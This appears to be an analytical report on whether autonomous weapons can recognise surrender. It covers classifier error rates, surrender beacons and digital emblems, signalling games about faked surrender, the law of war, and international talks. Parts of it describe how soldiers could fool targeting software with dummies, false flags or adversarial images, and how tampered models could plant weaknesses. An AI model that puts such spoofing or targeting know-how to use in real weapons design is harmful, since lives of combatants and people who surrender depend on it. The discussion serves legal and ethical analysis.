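A useful test of the software would include recordings of failed surrenders, scenes at night and in smoke, wounded people, mixed groups, and fighters who have raised their arms for some other reason. Testers would also show the recordings to human operators, because without a human score it would be hard to say how good the software was. Devitt and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority, and one common error was to see hostile intent in innocent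 behaviour.

### When surrender is rare

High accuracy can also be misleading, because most of the people a weapon encounters in battle are not surrendering. Suppose it encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 20 are surrendering and 980 are still fighting, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about each group. These numbers are invented, and 95% is probably generous in combat conditions.

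The classifier recognises 19 of the 20 people who are surrendering and misses one. It also wrongly returns "surrender" for 5% of the 980 fighters, which is 49 people. It has therefore returned "surrender" 68 times and been right 19 times:

19 / (19 + 49) = 28%

Fewer than a third of the software's "surrender" verdicts are correct. Only one in 932 of its "fighting" verdicts is wrong, but each of those errors is a surrendering person whom the weapon may unlawfully kill.

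The designers can change this balance. A classifier usually gives each person a score for how closely he resembles someone surrendering, and returns "surrender" if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold protects more of the people who are surrendering but also spares more fighters who are not. The table shows how large the effect is if the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width. The fractions are averages over many sets of 1,000 people.

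| Threshold | Surrendering people recognised (of 20) | Surrendering people missed | Fighters spared (of 980) | "Surrender" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 19.98 | 0.02 | 413 | 5% |
| Low | 19.8 | 0.2 | 164 | 11% |
| Original | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 16.6 | 3.4 | 10 | 63% |
| Very high | 11.6 | 8.4 | 1 | 92% |

A dangerous classifier can score well in the last column. At the highest threshold, 92% of "surrender" verdicts are correct, but the software misses 8 of the 20 people who are giving up. At the original threshold, most "surrender" verdicts are wrong, yet the weapon still identifies 931 of the 980 fighters. Whether recognising 19 surrenders justifies sparing 49 fighters by mistake depends on how much harm those fighters can do.

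A second picture from the same position is likely to produce the same mistake as the first, because the same arm is hidden in both. To get a different view, the weapon would have to move, which takes time and may expose it to fire. If the errors in the two pictures were independent, a weapon that spared anyone the software classed as surrendering in either one would miss only one surrendering person in 400 instead of one in 20, but it would also spare about 96 fighters instead of 49.

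The share of correct verdicts also changes during a battle, rising as surrender becomes more common even if the software doesn't improve. If a garrison is collapsing and 250 of the 1,000 soldiers want to give up, the same classifier at the original threshold recognises about 238 of them and mistakenly spares about 38 fighters, so 86% of its "surrender" verdicts are correct.

Armies would probably come under pressure to set the threshold for recognizing surrender too high. If the weapon wrongly spares a fighter, he may shoot at someone the next day, and the army that spared him will notice. If it kills someone who is surrendering, there may be no record of the mistake, just as the log of the 2004 Apache attack in Iraq omitted the driver's apparent attempt to give up. An army that adjusts the software only in response to the errors it notices will wrongly spare fewer fighters but kill more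 people who are trying to surrender.

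## Could soldiers signal surrender in a form machines can read, and could it be faked?

A coded radio message is much easier for a machine to read than raised hands, so several researchers have proposed giving soldiers an electronic way to surrender. Their proposals have not gone beyond designs and early tests. An electronic signal could prevent many perception errors, but it would not show whether the sender really intends to surrender.

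### Beacons and tags

Sparrow describes the simplest version, a surrender beacon. Every military unit would carry a device that broadcasts an agreed signal on an agreed frequency, and autonomous weapons would not attack anyone who had switched one on. He thinks aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry beacons, which would also help their crews surrender to human enemies. He finds it harder to imagine every infantry unit carrying one, let alone every soldier, and he calls it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents could afford them. His proposal includes no way for a weapon to check that a beacon is authentic.

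Devitt and colleagues propose a communications network called PAUSE, which could carry surrender messages from beacons or phones. It would use Whiteflag, an open protocol for digital versions of signs such as the white flag and the red cross. The sender posts a standard message to a blockchain, a record that many computers share and that is hard to alter. Recipients can then verify who sent it. The sender can also encrypt the message so that only chosen recipients can read it, which matters to a soldier whose own side might shoot him for surrendering.

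Devitt and colleagues suggest that the Whiteflag network might have saved Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. That seems optimistic, because a soldier under attack in a trench would have needed a working device and a connection, and the attackers would have had to receive his message in time. If communications fail, the copies of the record update once the connection returns. A court could use that record later, but the update would come too late to stop the attack. Whiteflag has reached level five of nine on a scale of technological readiness, meaning it works technically but still needs operational testing.

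Hinck and colleagues start with a design for hospitals. The hospital broadcasts a radar signal, which an approaching weapon uses to locate the transmitter. The weapon looks up that position in a database of protected sites, then sends a radio pulse to the hospital's RFID tag, a chip that replies with stored information. If the tag replies correctly, the weapon must break off its attack and leave the area. If the weapon can't reach the database, a human could decide.

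A surrendering soldier can't carry a radar transmitter, so Hinck and colleagues propose that manufacturers put an RFID tag in every hand-held weapon. Autonomous weapons would treat anyone without a tag as protected, so a soldier could surrender by putting down his rifle and walking away from it.

Tagging rifles is safer than relying on a surrender beacon, because a broken tag spares a fighter, while a broken beacon leaves a surrendering soldier exposed to attack. Tags would also protect civilians and wounded soldiers who have lost their weapons. But it is hard to see why either side in a war would agree to fit its own rifles with chips that help enemy machines find its soldiers. A soldier who removed the tag could keep both his rifle and his protection, and jamming the tags could make a whole army look unarmed. Range is also a problem, since many tags work only over a few metres and the best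 over about two kilometres.

To prevent forged emblems, Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates like those that websites use. A trusted organisation, such as the ICRC, signs a small file to vouch for the holder and can revoke it if the holder misuses it. It could also revoke every certificate belonging to one side in a war. That may be reasonable for hospitals, but a soldier needs nobody's permission to surrender, and revoking a whole army's surrender certificates would expose soldiers who had never misused them to attack.

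### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The most advanced project of this kind is meant to protect computers. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says the organization has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem that would mark a hospital's servers as protected, just as a red cross painted on the roof marks the building. The emblem would identify medical and humanitarian services that the law already protects, and it is not designed to signal surrender.

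The emblem is a digital signature that tells an attacker that a system is protected. The ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. Further testing will take several years. States would also have to add the emblem to the law of war by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol. The annex already specifies a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, whose red crosses are invisible at night, so states could in principle add a surrender beacon the same way.

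The technical standards are at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group that must agree on requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol, according to its *Digital Emblems (diem)*. The requirements were still a draft in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is working on a technical report scheduled for January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. The ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) describes a conference in China in November 2026 where the organization was still presenting the emblem as a project.

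The draft requirements in *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) cover hospitals, cultural sites, journalists, peacekeepers and wetlands, but not surrender. The first standard would also suit a soldier badly, because it identifies each protected asset by an internet domain name and the working group has excluded short-range methods such as QR codes and Bluetooth. An emblem under the laws of war also needs authorisation from a state or another competent body, and a soldier's own government would be unlikely to authorise his surrender.

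Some of Fainchtein and colleagues' reasoning about emblems applies to surrender beacons. They argue that attackers will respect emblems only if they are confident that targets can't fake protection and that checking for an emblem won't warn the target of an attack. They also note that someone might replay an emblem after its owner has removed it. An enemy could similarly record a soldier's surrender signal and rebroadcast it from a tank. Including the time and place in the signed message would make this harder, but a stolen beacon could still produce a new signal that appears valid.

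An emblem can't physically stop an attack, but Philippe Stoll, who works on the project for the ICRC, says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that attackers "won't be able to say, 'I didn't know.'" A surrender beacon could serve the same purpose if it recorded the weapon's reply. For hospital servers, such proof conflicts with the need to let attackers check for an emblem in secret. The conflict is smaller for surrender because the soldier already knows he is in danger. A reply would also tell him that the weapon had received his signal, which he can't know when he raises his hands in front of a camera. The main drawback for the attacker would be that the reply might reveal the weapon's position.

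### Who has to make surrender work?

A beacon makes the person surrendering responsible for being understood by the machine. Sparrow points out that a beacon removes the recognition problem only if it is the sole way to surrender to an autonomous weapon. If raised hands also count, the weapon must still be able to recognise them. But under a beacon-only rule, a soldier who has lost his beacon, or whose battery is dead, can't surrender to a machine at all, even if any human could see that he was trying to.

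The best defence of weapons that recognise only beacons is that no system can guarantee that every surrender succeeds. Soldiers already die because the enemy misses their signals. If armies agreed to carry beacons, a designer who made a weapon obey them would arguably have done enough. Sparrow considers this contestable, because sending a weapon that may attack people who are plainly surrendering looks uncomfortably close to denying quarter. His worry seems justified, since missing a signal by accident is different from building a weapon to ignore every signal except one. Article 41 doesn't make protection depend on owning any equipment, so a beacon-only rule would probably require a change in the law.

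Such a rule would hurt irregular fighters most. Sparrow argues that a state fighting them has a moral duty to accept their surrender and a political interest in doing so. He concludes that beacons might work only in wars between regular armies. Devitt and colleagues propose using messages from ordinary phones, which would reduce the need for special equipment but still depend on a network that fighting may have destroyed.

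Regular soldiers would also depend on their own army to issue the beacons. A commander who expects desertions could withhold them, and an unencrypted signal would let him identify anyone giving up. Swissinfo quotes an ICRC official who says marking ambulances from 1864 onwards made them safer, although some people might have feared it would attract attacks. But surrendering soldiers face a danger that ambulances usually don't, because their own side may fire on them, as Russian forces reportedly have in Ukraine. Jamming by either army could also block the signal, and an attacker that jams enemy drones might unintentionally block the beacons of people trying to surrender to it.

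These problems would be less serious if a beacon were only one of several valid ways to surrender. It could help a tank crew who can't show their hands from inside the vehicle, and soldiers without a beacon would be no worse off than they are today.

### Why fakers can ruin a signal

Even if beacons always worked and nobody could forge them, an attacker would still have to decide whether the person who switched one on had really stopped fighting. Game theorists call this a signalling game, in which one player knows something the other doesn't, and the other has to respond to a signal that may be dishonest.

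Let *q* be the share of surrender signals that are genuine, *H* the harm of killing someone who has surrendered, and *L* the loss from sparing a faker. If the attacker fires on everyone who signals, the average harm is *qH*. If it holds fire, the average loss is (1 − *q*)*L*. Holding fire is better when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*L*, which means *q* > *L* / (*H* + *L*)

If *H* is 9 and *L* is 1, the threshold is 0.1, so the attacker should hold fire even if almost nine out of ten signals are fake. If it regards the two errors as equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

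Suppose 105 soldiers face an autonomous weapon. Five want to surrender and 100 want to keep fighting. If only the five send the signal, *q* is 1 and the weapon should spare them all. But once the others learn that the signal stops attacks, they have a reason to send it too. If 45 of them do, *q* falls to 5/50, or exactly 0.1. If all 100 do, *q* falls to 5/105, or just under 0.05. By this calculation the attacker should then ignore the signal, and the five who meant it lose their protection. Soldiers who fake surrender to protect themselves also make the signal less reliable for everyone who later wants to surrender.

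Anyone can easily switch on a surrender beacon, whether or not they mean to surrender. If a weapon spares people who use one, everyone has a reason to use it, so the signal no longer distinguishes those who have given up from those who haven't. Certificates don't solve this problem, because they can prove which device sent a message but not what its owner plans to do next.

A signal can separate honest soldiers from fakers only if fakers lose more by sending it. Suppose that being spared is worth 10 points to a faker and that he loses 2 points by faking, perhaps because he has to stop shooting for a while. Faking is worthwhile if his chance of being spared is above 20%. In equilibrium, 45 soldiers fake alongside five who mean to surrender, so 10% of those who signal are sincere, and the attacker does equally well by firing or holding fire. It spares 20% of those who signal, so faking breaks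 even. On average, it kills four of the five soldiers who meant to surrender.

If faking means a loss of 8, the same calculation gives a survival rate of 80%. If the loss is more than 10, faking is never worthwhile, and the attacker can safely spare everyone who signals. The loss must fall mainly on fakers, though. If honest soldiers also valued being spared at 10 and lost more than 10 by surrendering, they wouldn't surrender either.

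Leaving weapons behind and walking into custody meets this condition well. A soldier who does this gives up his rifle, position and freedom, which he would want to keep if he hoped to fight on but would miss little if he wanted to stop fighting.

Custody also makes a soldier's intentions less important. A man who planned a trick but is now disarmed and under guard can do little harm, so *L* falls. If *L* falls from 1 to 0.1 while *H* stays at 9, the threshold drops from 10% to about 1%.

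Captors can apply this test in stages. Suppose all 105 soldiers send the signal and the attacker orders them to leave their weapons and come into the open. If the five honest soldiers and 20 of the fakers obey, honest soldiers make up 20% of the remaining group, up from 5%. If the attacker then orders that group to walk to its lines, and the five honest soldiers and only four fakers go, the share rises to 56%. The numbers are invented, but Ukrainian operators have used a similar procedure, giving orders one at a time and watching whether the soldiers obey.

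There are two exceptions. A suicide bomber wants to reach his captors, so his willingness to walk towards them doesn't show that his surrender is real. Captors therefore need to stop people at a distance and search them, preferably with a robot first. Badly wounded soldiers may be unable to obey any order, so their failure to move isn't evidence that they are faking.

### Fooling the software

Soldiers could also fake surrender to a weapon that relies on its camera. They might put a dummy with raised arms beside a gun, or hang a white flag from a vehicle they are still using. Devitt and colleagues discuss a similar trick, painting a red cross on a tank, and suggest that software should detect the tank's outline as well as the cross and check whether other sources report a humanitarian vehicle in the area. This works because the tank's outline conflicts with the cross. It is harder to detect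 a person faking surrender, because a fighter who raises his hands as a trick looks just like someone surrendering.

Attackers can also fool software with an adversarial example, an image altered so that the software misclassifies it, often in a way a person wouldn't notice. Hinck and colleagues say that developers must harden their classifiers against such images. Devitt and colleagues would also protect the training data from tampering and forbid developers to build on models from unverified sources, because someone could have planted weaknesses in those models.

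A fake surrender that works on one weapon would probably work on every weapon that runs the same software. Human soldiers differ in what convinces them, so a trick that fools one guard may fail with the next. The army could update the software once it discovered the trick, but if the update made its weapons ignore a particular gesture, they would also ignore soldiers who used that gesture to surrender sincerely.

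Keeping a human involved only partly solves the problem. Devitt and colleagues describe a system in which a weapon holds fire if either its operator or its software identifies the target as protected. A person who has surrendered is then at risk only if both miss the surrender, but someone faking surrender has to fool only one of them.

Devitt and colleagues suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately deceiving protective software. The existing ban on perfidy in Article 37 may not cover a soldier who fools a drone only to survive, because it requires that someone be killed, injured or captured. Sparrow still considers this deception illegal, but he thinks soldiers may lawfully stop firing and hope that the weapon overlooks them.

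### When the machine cannot take prisoners

Soldiers risk little by faking surrender to a weapon that can't take prisoners. As Sparrow explains, they could signal surrender whenever it was about to attack, wait until it left, and start fighting again. If the weapon sent no recordings back, or if the soldiers destroyed it, the trick might go undiscovered and unpunished. Recognising a repeat faker would also be hard, because the weapon would have to establish that both the earlier surrender and the new one were false.

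Some soldiers who return to the fight will have surrendered sincerely. Sparrow argues that if people surrender to a machine and nobody comes to take them prisoner, they may take up arms again after a reasonable time. To the attacker, they might look the same as people who planned to return all along. Armies might come to distrust every surrender to a machine, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

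The Ukrainian practice of leading people to soldiers who can take custody is the best available remedy, but it works only if those soldiers are within reach and something can watch the prisoners on the way. A long-range weapon far behind enemy lines meets neither condition. It might be able to order people away from their weapons and then destroy the weapons, so that anyone faking surrender would at least lose them. But Sparrow warns that almost any attack powerful enough to disable a weapon puts people nearby at risk.

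### The duty to spare

The inequality explains why fake surrenders make armies less willing to hold fire, but it is not a legal test for when they may kill. An attacker may not lawfully weigh *H* against *L* for someone who has clearly surrendered. Even if 95 out of 100 recent signals were false, that would not make the five people who really surrendered lawful targets. A policy of attacking everyone who used the signal could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 forbids.

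Sparrow accepts that soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering if they can reasonably conclude that it is a trick. A man who raises one hand while reaching for a grenade gives them reason to think so. If other soldiers have faked surrender, that is much weaker evidence about him, though it may justify approaching him more cautiously.

An army must accept surrender even when holding prisoners is difficult and some of those it has to release may fight again. If it expects many false surrenders, it can keep people farther away, ask for more proof that they have disarmed, or send a robot to search them first, but it can't lawfully program its weapons to ignore surrender.

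## May a weapon be used if it cannot recognise surrender?

An army can probably use a weapon that cannot recognise surrender if a person checks the targets just before launch and the weapon strikes soon afterwards. Artillery shells can't recognise surrender either, and they are lawful. The case is much weaker for a weapon that patrols for hours and attacks people nobody has looked at.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

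Soldiers sometimes miss a surrender too, so occasional mistakes don't automatically rule out a weapon. Sparrow describes three standards of reliability that a weapon might have to meet.

The lowest, which he calls the empirical standard, requires the weapon to do about as well as soldiers actually do in combat, including soldiers who are careless or don't bother to look. This standard suits consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. If a machine kills fewer surrendering people than the soldiers it replaces, using it makes war less terrible. But error rates alone aren't enough to establish that it kills fewer. Suppose that soldiers and machines both miss one surrender in ten, and that cheap machines allow an army to attack five times as often. Five times as many surrendering people might die, so a consequentialist should count deaths over the whole war.

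Under the reasonable expectation standard, the weapon has to recognise surrender as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check for it. This fits deontological ethics, which holds that good overall results can't override people's rights and duties. On this view, a person who is surrendering is owed the same care whether the enemy sends a soldier or a robot.

The most demanding standard is near-perfect recognition of surrender. When a careful soldier kills someone whose surrender he could not have noticed, we don't blame him, but he has still killed a person he had a duty not to attack. Sparrow suggests that the reasonable expectation standard may confuse what soldiers can be blamed for with what their duty requires. Human eyesight and attention are limited, but there is no obvious limit to how well a machine could recognise things. He finds this argument more contentious and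 doesn't choose between the three standards.

Demanding near perfection might force an army to send soldiers who miss many surrenders instead of a machine that misses few. The reasonable expectation standard seems the most defensible, and it is the closest to the legal test of who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. A machine can't make an effort, though, so the standard has to apply to the people who design, test and launch it.

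### Tight and long leashes

A ship's crew can surrender while a torpedo is already in the water. An American Mk 48 may run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range. If it sinks the ship anyway, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship was a legitimate target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering. He describes such a weapon as on a "tight leash" because it has only a few possible targets, a person is observing them at launch, and they have little time to surrender before it strikes. The person who launches it can therefore check for signs of surrender.

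Sparrow's example of a "long leash" is an uncrewed submarine with orders to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Whoever launches it doesn't know which ships it will meet, let alone whether their crews will have surrendered by then. He is undecided about such weapons. If the risk is low enough, perhaps the person who launches one could accept responsibility for it. But it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

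The distinction is easier to apply with numbers. Consider two loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that can circle before diving onto a target. Neither can recognise surrender. Suppose each enemy soldier has a 1% chance of surrendering in any hour.

The first munition flies for two minutes. Its operator watches three soldiers firing from a trench and launches it to attack whichever of them it detects first. The chance that any one of them surrenders before it arrives is about 0.03%, so checking at launch is almost as good as checking at impact. But if half of a collapsing garrison surrenders within ten minutes, the chance of a surrender during the flight rises to 13%, and the operator should wait. If he can see raised hands through the munition's camera and can still abort, the check he made at launch no longer excuses him.

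The second munition patrols for six hours and attacks the first person it detects in enemy uniform. By the end, about 6% of the soldiers will have surrendered. As Sparrow points out, the risk doesn't rise in proportion to time, because captors take prisoners away. If people who surrender stay within the weapon's reach for half an hour on average, they make up about 0.5% of the soldiers it might find, 15 times the figure for the two-minute flight. If nobody collects them, as may happen far behind the lines, their share rises towards 6%.

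The number of possible targets also matters. Sparrow suggests that if an autonomous weapon is simply a weapon, launching it is most naturally seen as attacking everyone it might strike. With 100 soldiers in the patrol area, the chance that at least one of them surrenders during the six hours is 99.8%. The munition can explode only once and will probably hit someone who is not surrendering, but its operator has almost certainly exposed a surrendering person to attack.

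The time between launch and impact is therefore at best a rough guide to how closely people control a weapon. A torpedo that runs for 40 minutes towards a ship the firing crew has just observed may be under closer human control than a munition that flies for five minutes into a trench nobody has looked at.

### Does launching it deny quarter?

The most serious legal charge is that using such a weapon amounts to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 forbids. The argument is that the weapon will attack people whether or not they surrender, that the commander knows this when he launches it, and that knowingly using a weapon that leaves people no opportunity to surrender denies them quarter.

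The first premise is true of the weapon, but the people it attacks may still have a chance to surrender to someone else. The commander can hardly dispute the second if he knows his equipment. The third is the most doubtful. Sparrow says it depends on whether the law requires armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or merely forbids them to deny it intentionally and absolutely. A commander might sincerely wish that his weapon were better at recognising surrender.

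The narrower reading fits existing practice better. Attackers have no general duty to offer a chance to surrender, and nobody thinks that a single artillery strike denies quarter. But a commander could use machines to bring about a result he may not lawfully order. The philosopher Nathan Wood, a strong defender of autonomous weapons, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) that the law restricts how armies use these weapons and gives no reason to ban them as a class. He concedes in a footnote, however, that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would breach Article 40. He concludes that autonomous weapons arguably need at least some minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless armies use them in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as in a single strike that cannot go on to kill the people it wounds.

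One six-hour munition would pass this test because it explodes only once. A relay of them over a surrounded garrison, with each munition replaced when it explodes, would fail if it continued until nobody was left. The same weapon can therefore be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another.

### Does anyone have to accept the surrender?

In the American view, a surrender counts only if the enemy can feasibly accept it. This might seem to excuse autonomous weapons entirely, because if a weapon can't take prisoners, nobody can surrender to it, and there is no surrender for it to recognise.

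Sparrow thinks this defence would make matters worse for weapons on a long leash. An army that sent a weapon to hunt people who could not surrender to it would, in his view, be denying quarter. If surrender counts without acceptance, as he believes, it is wrong to attack someone who has surrendered even if nobody is nearby to capture them. Using a weapon on a long leash is therefore hard to justify whether or not surrender requires acceptance.

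An army might defend using a munition that cannot recognise surrender by arguing that enemy soldiers can surrender to its troops instead. Bomber crews can't take prisoners either, but people under the bombs may be able to surrender to ground troops. For this defence to work, the army would need troops within reach, and it would have to keep the munition away from the route to them so that surrendering soldiers could get there alive. The defence fails far behind enemy lines, where soldiers have no opposing troops to surrender to.

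### Is checking at launch enough?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Wood makes the best argument that a check at launch satisfies this duty. He cites the Rendulic Rule, from the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals after the Second World War. It judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he planned, authorised or carried out an attack. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear who is badly wounded, while the crew of a fast aircraft can't, so the law expects less of the crew. Wood also argues that a machine makes no decisions and only carries out a process that a person started, so the commander's judgement at launch is what matters legally. According to Sparrow, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt similarly holds the person who authorises the launch responsible for the results.

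Sparrow's objection concerns whom a commander must take precautions for. A commander who calculates that only 0.5% of possible targets will have surrendered has considered surrendering soldiers in general. If he owes a duty to the particular person the weapon is about to kill, he hasn't fulfilled it, because nobody has checked whether that person has surrendered. Sparrow leaves open whether commanders owe this duty to each individual.

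The Rendulic Rule helps a commander who couldn't get the information more than one who chose a weapon that prevented him from getting it. If he could have sent a remotely operated drone over the same trench, an operator would have seen the raised hands. Wood himself argues that the law sometimes requires commanders to choose the less harmful weapon. In his example, a bomb dropped on an enemy headquarters would kill everyone, including up to ten civilians, while an autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and mistake three to five civilians for fighters, so the commander must send the drone. Article 57's rule on choosing weapons is about civilian harm, so it doesn't directly settle the matter for surrendering soldiers. But the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 give similar grounds for requiring a weapon that lets someone see them surrender, at least when one is available and would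 be effective.

### Better or worse than what?

The ICRC wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that protecting those out of the fight takes "difficult and highly contextual, conduct-, intent- and causality-related legal assessments by humans". These assessments have to concern a specific attack, so a commander can't make them hours in advance, before he knows whom the weapon will find. Software may be unable to make them once the weapon has found someone. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty to such a weapon being triggered by its surroundings, which means its user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. The campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

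Defenders reply that the critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, sets out the roboticist Ronald Arkin's case. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so an army can program it to wait for more information even if it is destroyed as a result. It doesn't hate the enemy or get exhausted, and it isn't subject to the stress that makes people disregard evidence they didn't expect. Its sensors may eventually outperform human eyes, and it can combine information from more sources than a soldier can. It can also record violations that soldiers might conceal.

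Waiting is the most relevant of these advantages, because a few more seconds often make a surrender clearer. But someone has to program the machine to wait, and an army that wants its drones to survive may not do so.

There is good evidence that soldiers make serious mistakes. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. People holding a gun are also more likely to think that someone else is holding one. These findings show that human judgement is poor in some situations, but not that machines can do better. Trabucco and Heller say that nobody has systematically compared soldiers and autonomous weapons on compliance with the laws of war. The two situations they analyse involve a parked truck and women cutting grass, not people trying to surrender.

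Wood is more confident, saying that machines can reliably recognise a person laying down arms and raising his hands, and that some existing weapons already do. He cites certain South Korean sentry guns that "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender, but such a claim is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Those guns are also fixed on a guarded border, where recognising surrender is easier than it is for a drone over a trench.

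Whether an autonomous weapon helps people who surrender depends largely on what it replaces. A shell can't recognise surrender, so replacing it with a munition that recognised even half of all surrenders would save some people. If the same munition replaced a remotely operated drone, it would probably kill some people whom the drone's operator would have spared.

### Ways round the problem

Armies could require a person to approve every attack. If approval is required only when the software reports low confidence, nobody will see the cases in which it classifies a surrendering man, wrongly but with high confidence, as still fighting. Sparrow adds that an army would lose the main advantages of autonomy, which are fighting without a radio link and reacting faster than people can. A weapon that must wait for approval is not really autonomous, but for attacks on people in trenches this favours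 the rule, because Ukrainian operators have shown that surrender to a supervised drone can work. The person also needs a clear picture and enough time to study it, because someone who approves a strike every few seconds may barely check each one.

A different solution is to let autonomous weapons attack only objects. John Canning, an early participant in the American policy debate, proposed targeting weapons instead of the people who use them. But according to Sparrow, tank crews who surrender typically stand on or beside the vehicle, so an anti-tank weapon that recognised only the tank could still kill them.

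Allowing weapons to attack only forces that are firing would protect anyone who had stopped. The enemy would soon learn to cease fire whenever the weapon was near, a tactic Sparrow considers perfectly ethical. The weapon could still suppress enemy fire, but it couldn't attack troops who were moving without firing, so armies might not accept the restriction.

Targets with nobody aboard raise no question of surrender. Missile interceptors already attack only machines, and Wood says the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or development are designed to destroy equipment. Sparrow's 2015 view that there would be little reason to build autonomous weapons if they could attack only one another therefore now seems too pessimistic. The remaining difficulty is knowing whether a target is uncrewed, since a robotic tank may look just like an ordinary one and some vehicles may be able to operate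 with or without a crew.

Sparrow puts most hope in restricting autonomous weapons to particular kinds of warfare. Submarines surface to surrender, so a weapon that attacks only submerged ones is very unlikely to hit a crew that has given up. The American CAPTOR mine, a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, worked this way. He would also allow autonomous weapons in combat between aircraft, where there is no agreed way to surrender. This exception is more troubling, because a pilot may want to surrender even without an agreed way to signal it. Neither exception covers attacks on infantry, whose surrender is the hardest for software to recognise.

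Armies can also combine restrictions. Boulanin and colleagues recommend limits on a weapon's targets, operating time and area, control over who else is in that area, and a way for people to supervise the weapon and intervene. For the six-hour munition, an army could require a person to check the area again every few minutes and have the weapon disarm itself if no one did. The Hague Convention of 1907 set an early precedent for this by prohibiting drifting naval contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. But states still allow anchored naval mines and anti-tank mines, neither of which can recognise surrender, so the law on mines supports both sides of the question.

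### What states have agreed

Current policies don't rule out weapons that can't recognise surrender. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Trabucco and Heller name Israel, Russia, China, the United States and the United Kingdom as the states most active in developing autonomous weapons, and say all five had refused to support a treaty banning them.

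International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019, the treaty's expert group affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that states can't transfer accountability to machines. The principles don't mention surrender.

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress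 on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the dispute over these elements' legal status but no provision on surrender. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate and renewed its call for binding rules. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on weapons that target people.

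Such a ban would do more for surrendering soldiers than a clause requiring weapons designers to respect surrender, because Article 41 already protects people who clearly surrender. It would prevent autonomous weapons from targeting infantry, who make up most of the difficult cases. Crews of tanks, ships and guns would remain at risk, since a weapon aimed at their equipment can kill them after they have surrendered.

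## What happens when two machine forces fight to the last unit?

If two machine forces fight until one is destroyed, the winner can lose much of its own force to an enemy that had almost no chance of winning. In a standard model, 100 units that fight 80 equally good ones destroy all 80 and lose 40. If the weaker side stops fighting after losing 30% of its units, and the stronger side then stops too, the two sides together lose about 42 units instead of 120.

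Human forces usually stop fighting long before they lose their last soldier. Machines lack some of the reasons people have for stopping, such as fear, but they still run out of power and ammunition.

### Machine against machine so far

Machines fight each other most often in the air over Ukraine, where interceptor drones destroy attack drones in flight. A pilot usually steers the interceptor by video, sometimes with software guiding the last stretch, while a long-range attack drone typically follows a route its crew programmed before launch. Most attack drones can't shoot back, so these encounters are closer to air defence than to a battle.

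The Khartiya brigade's robot assault north of Kharkiv was more like a battle. Ukraine used about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. 404 Media quotes the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters watched footage of Russian FPV drones diving at the robots. One drone nearly destroyed a robot, which fired its machine gun at the Russian line. Pilots steer FPV drones, and most Ukrainian ground robots have remote operators, so people probably made the decisions on both sides.

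Reports conflict on whether armed ground robots have fought each other. In March 2026, Yuriy Poritsky, head of the robot maker DevDroid, said that Ukrainian and Russian robots had already clashed with no people at the scene, according to a BBC report relayed by DroneXL (2026). Audacy's *Ukraine deploys armed ground robots against Russian forces* repeats the claim with the same quotations, so it adds no independent support. Two months later, Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said "we're counting down to a robot-against-robot engagement", according to RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026).

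Poritsky may have been counting a brief exchange that Tollast hadn't heard of or wouldn't call an engagement. But Poritsky sells robots, and the reports of his claim give no place or date, so it remains unproven. Even if he is right, people were still involved, because human operators make every firing decision for Ukraine's armed ground robots, according to DroneXL.

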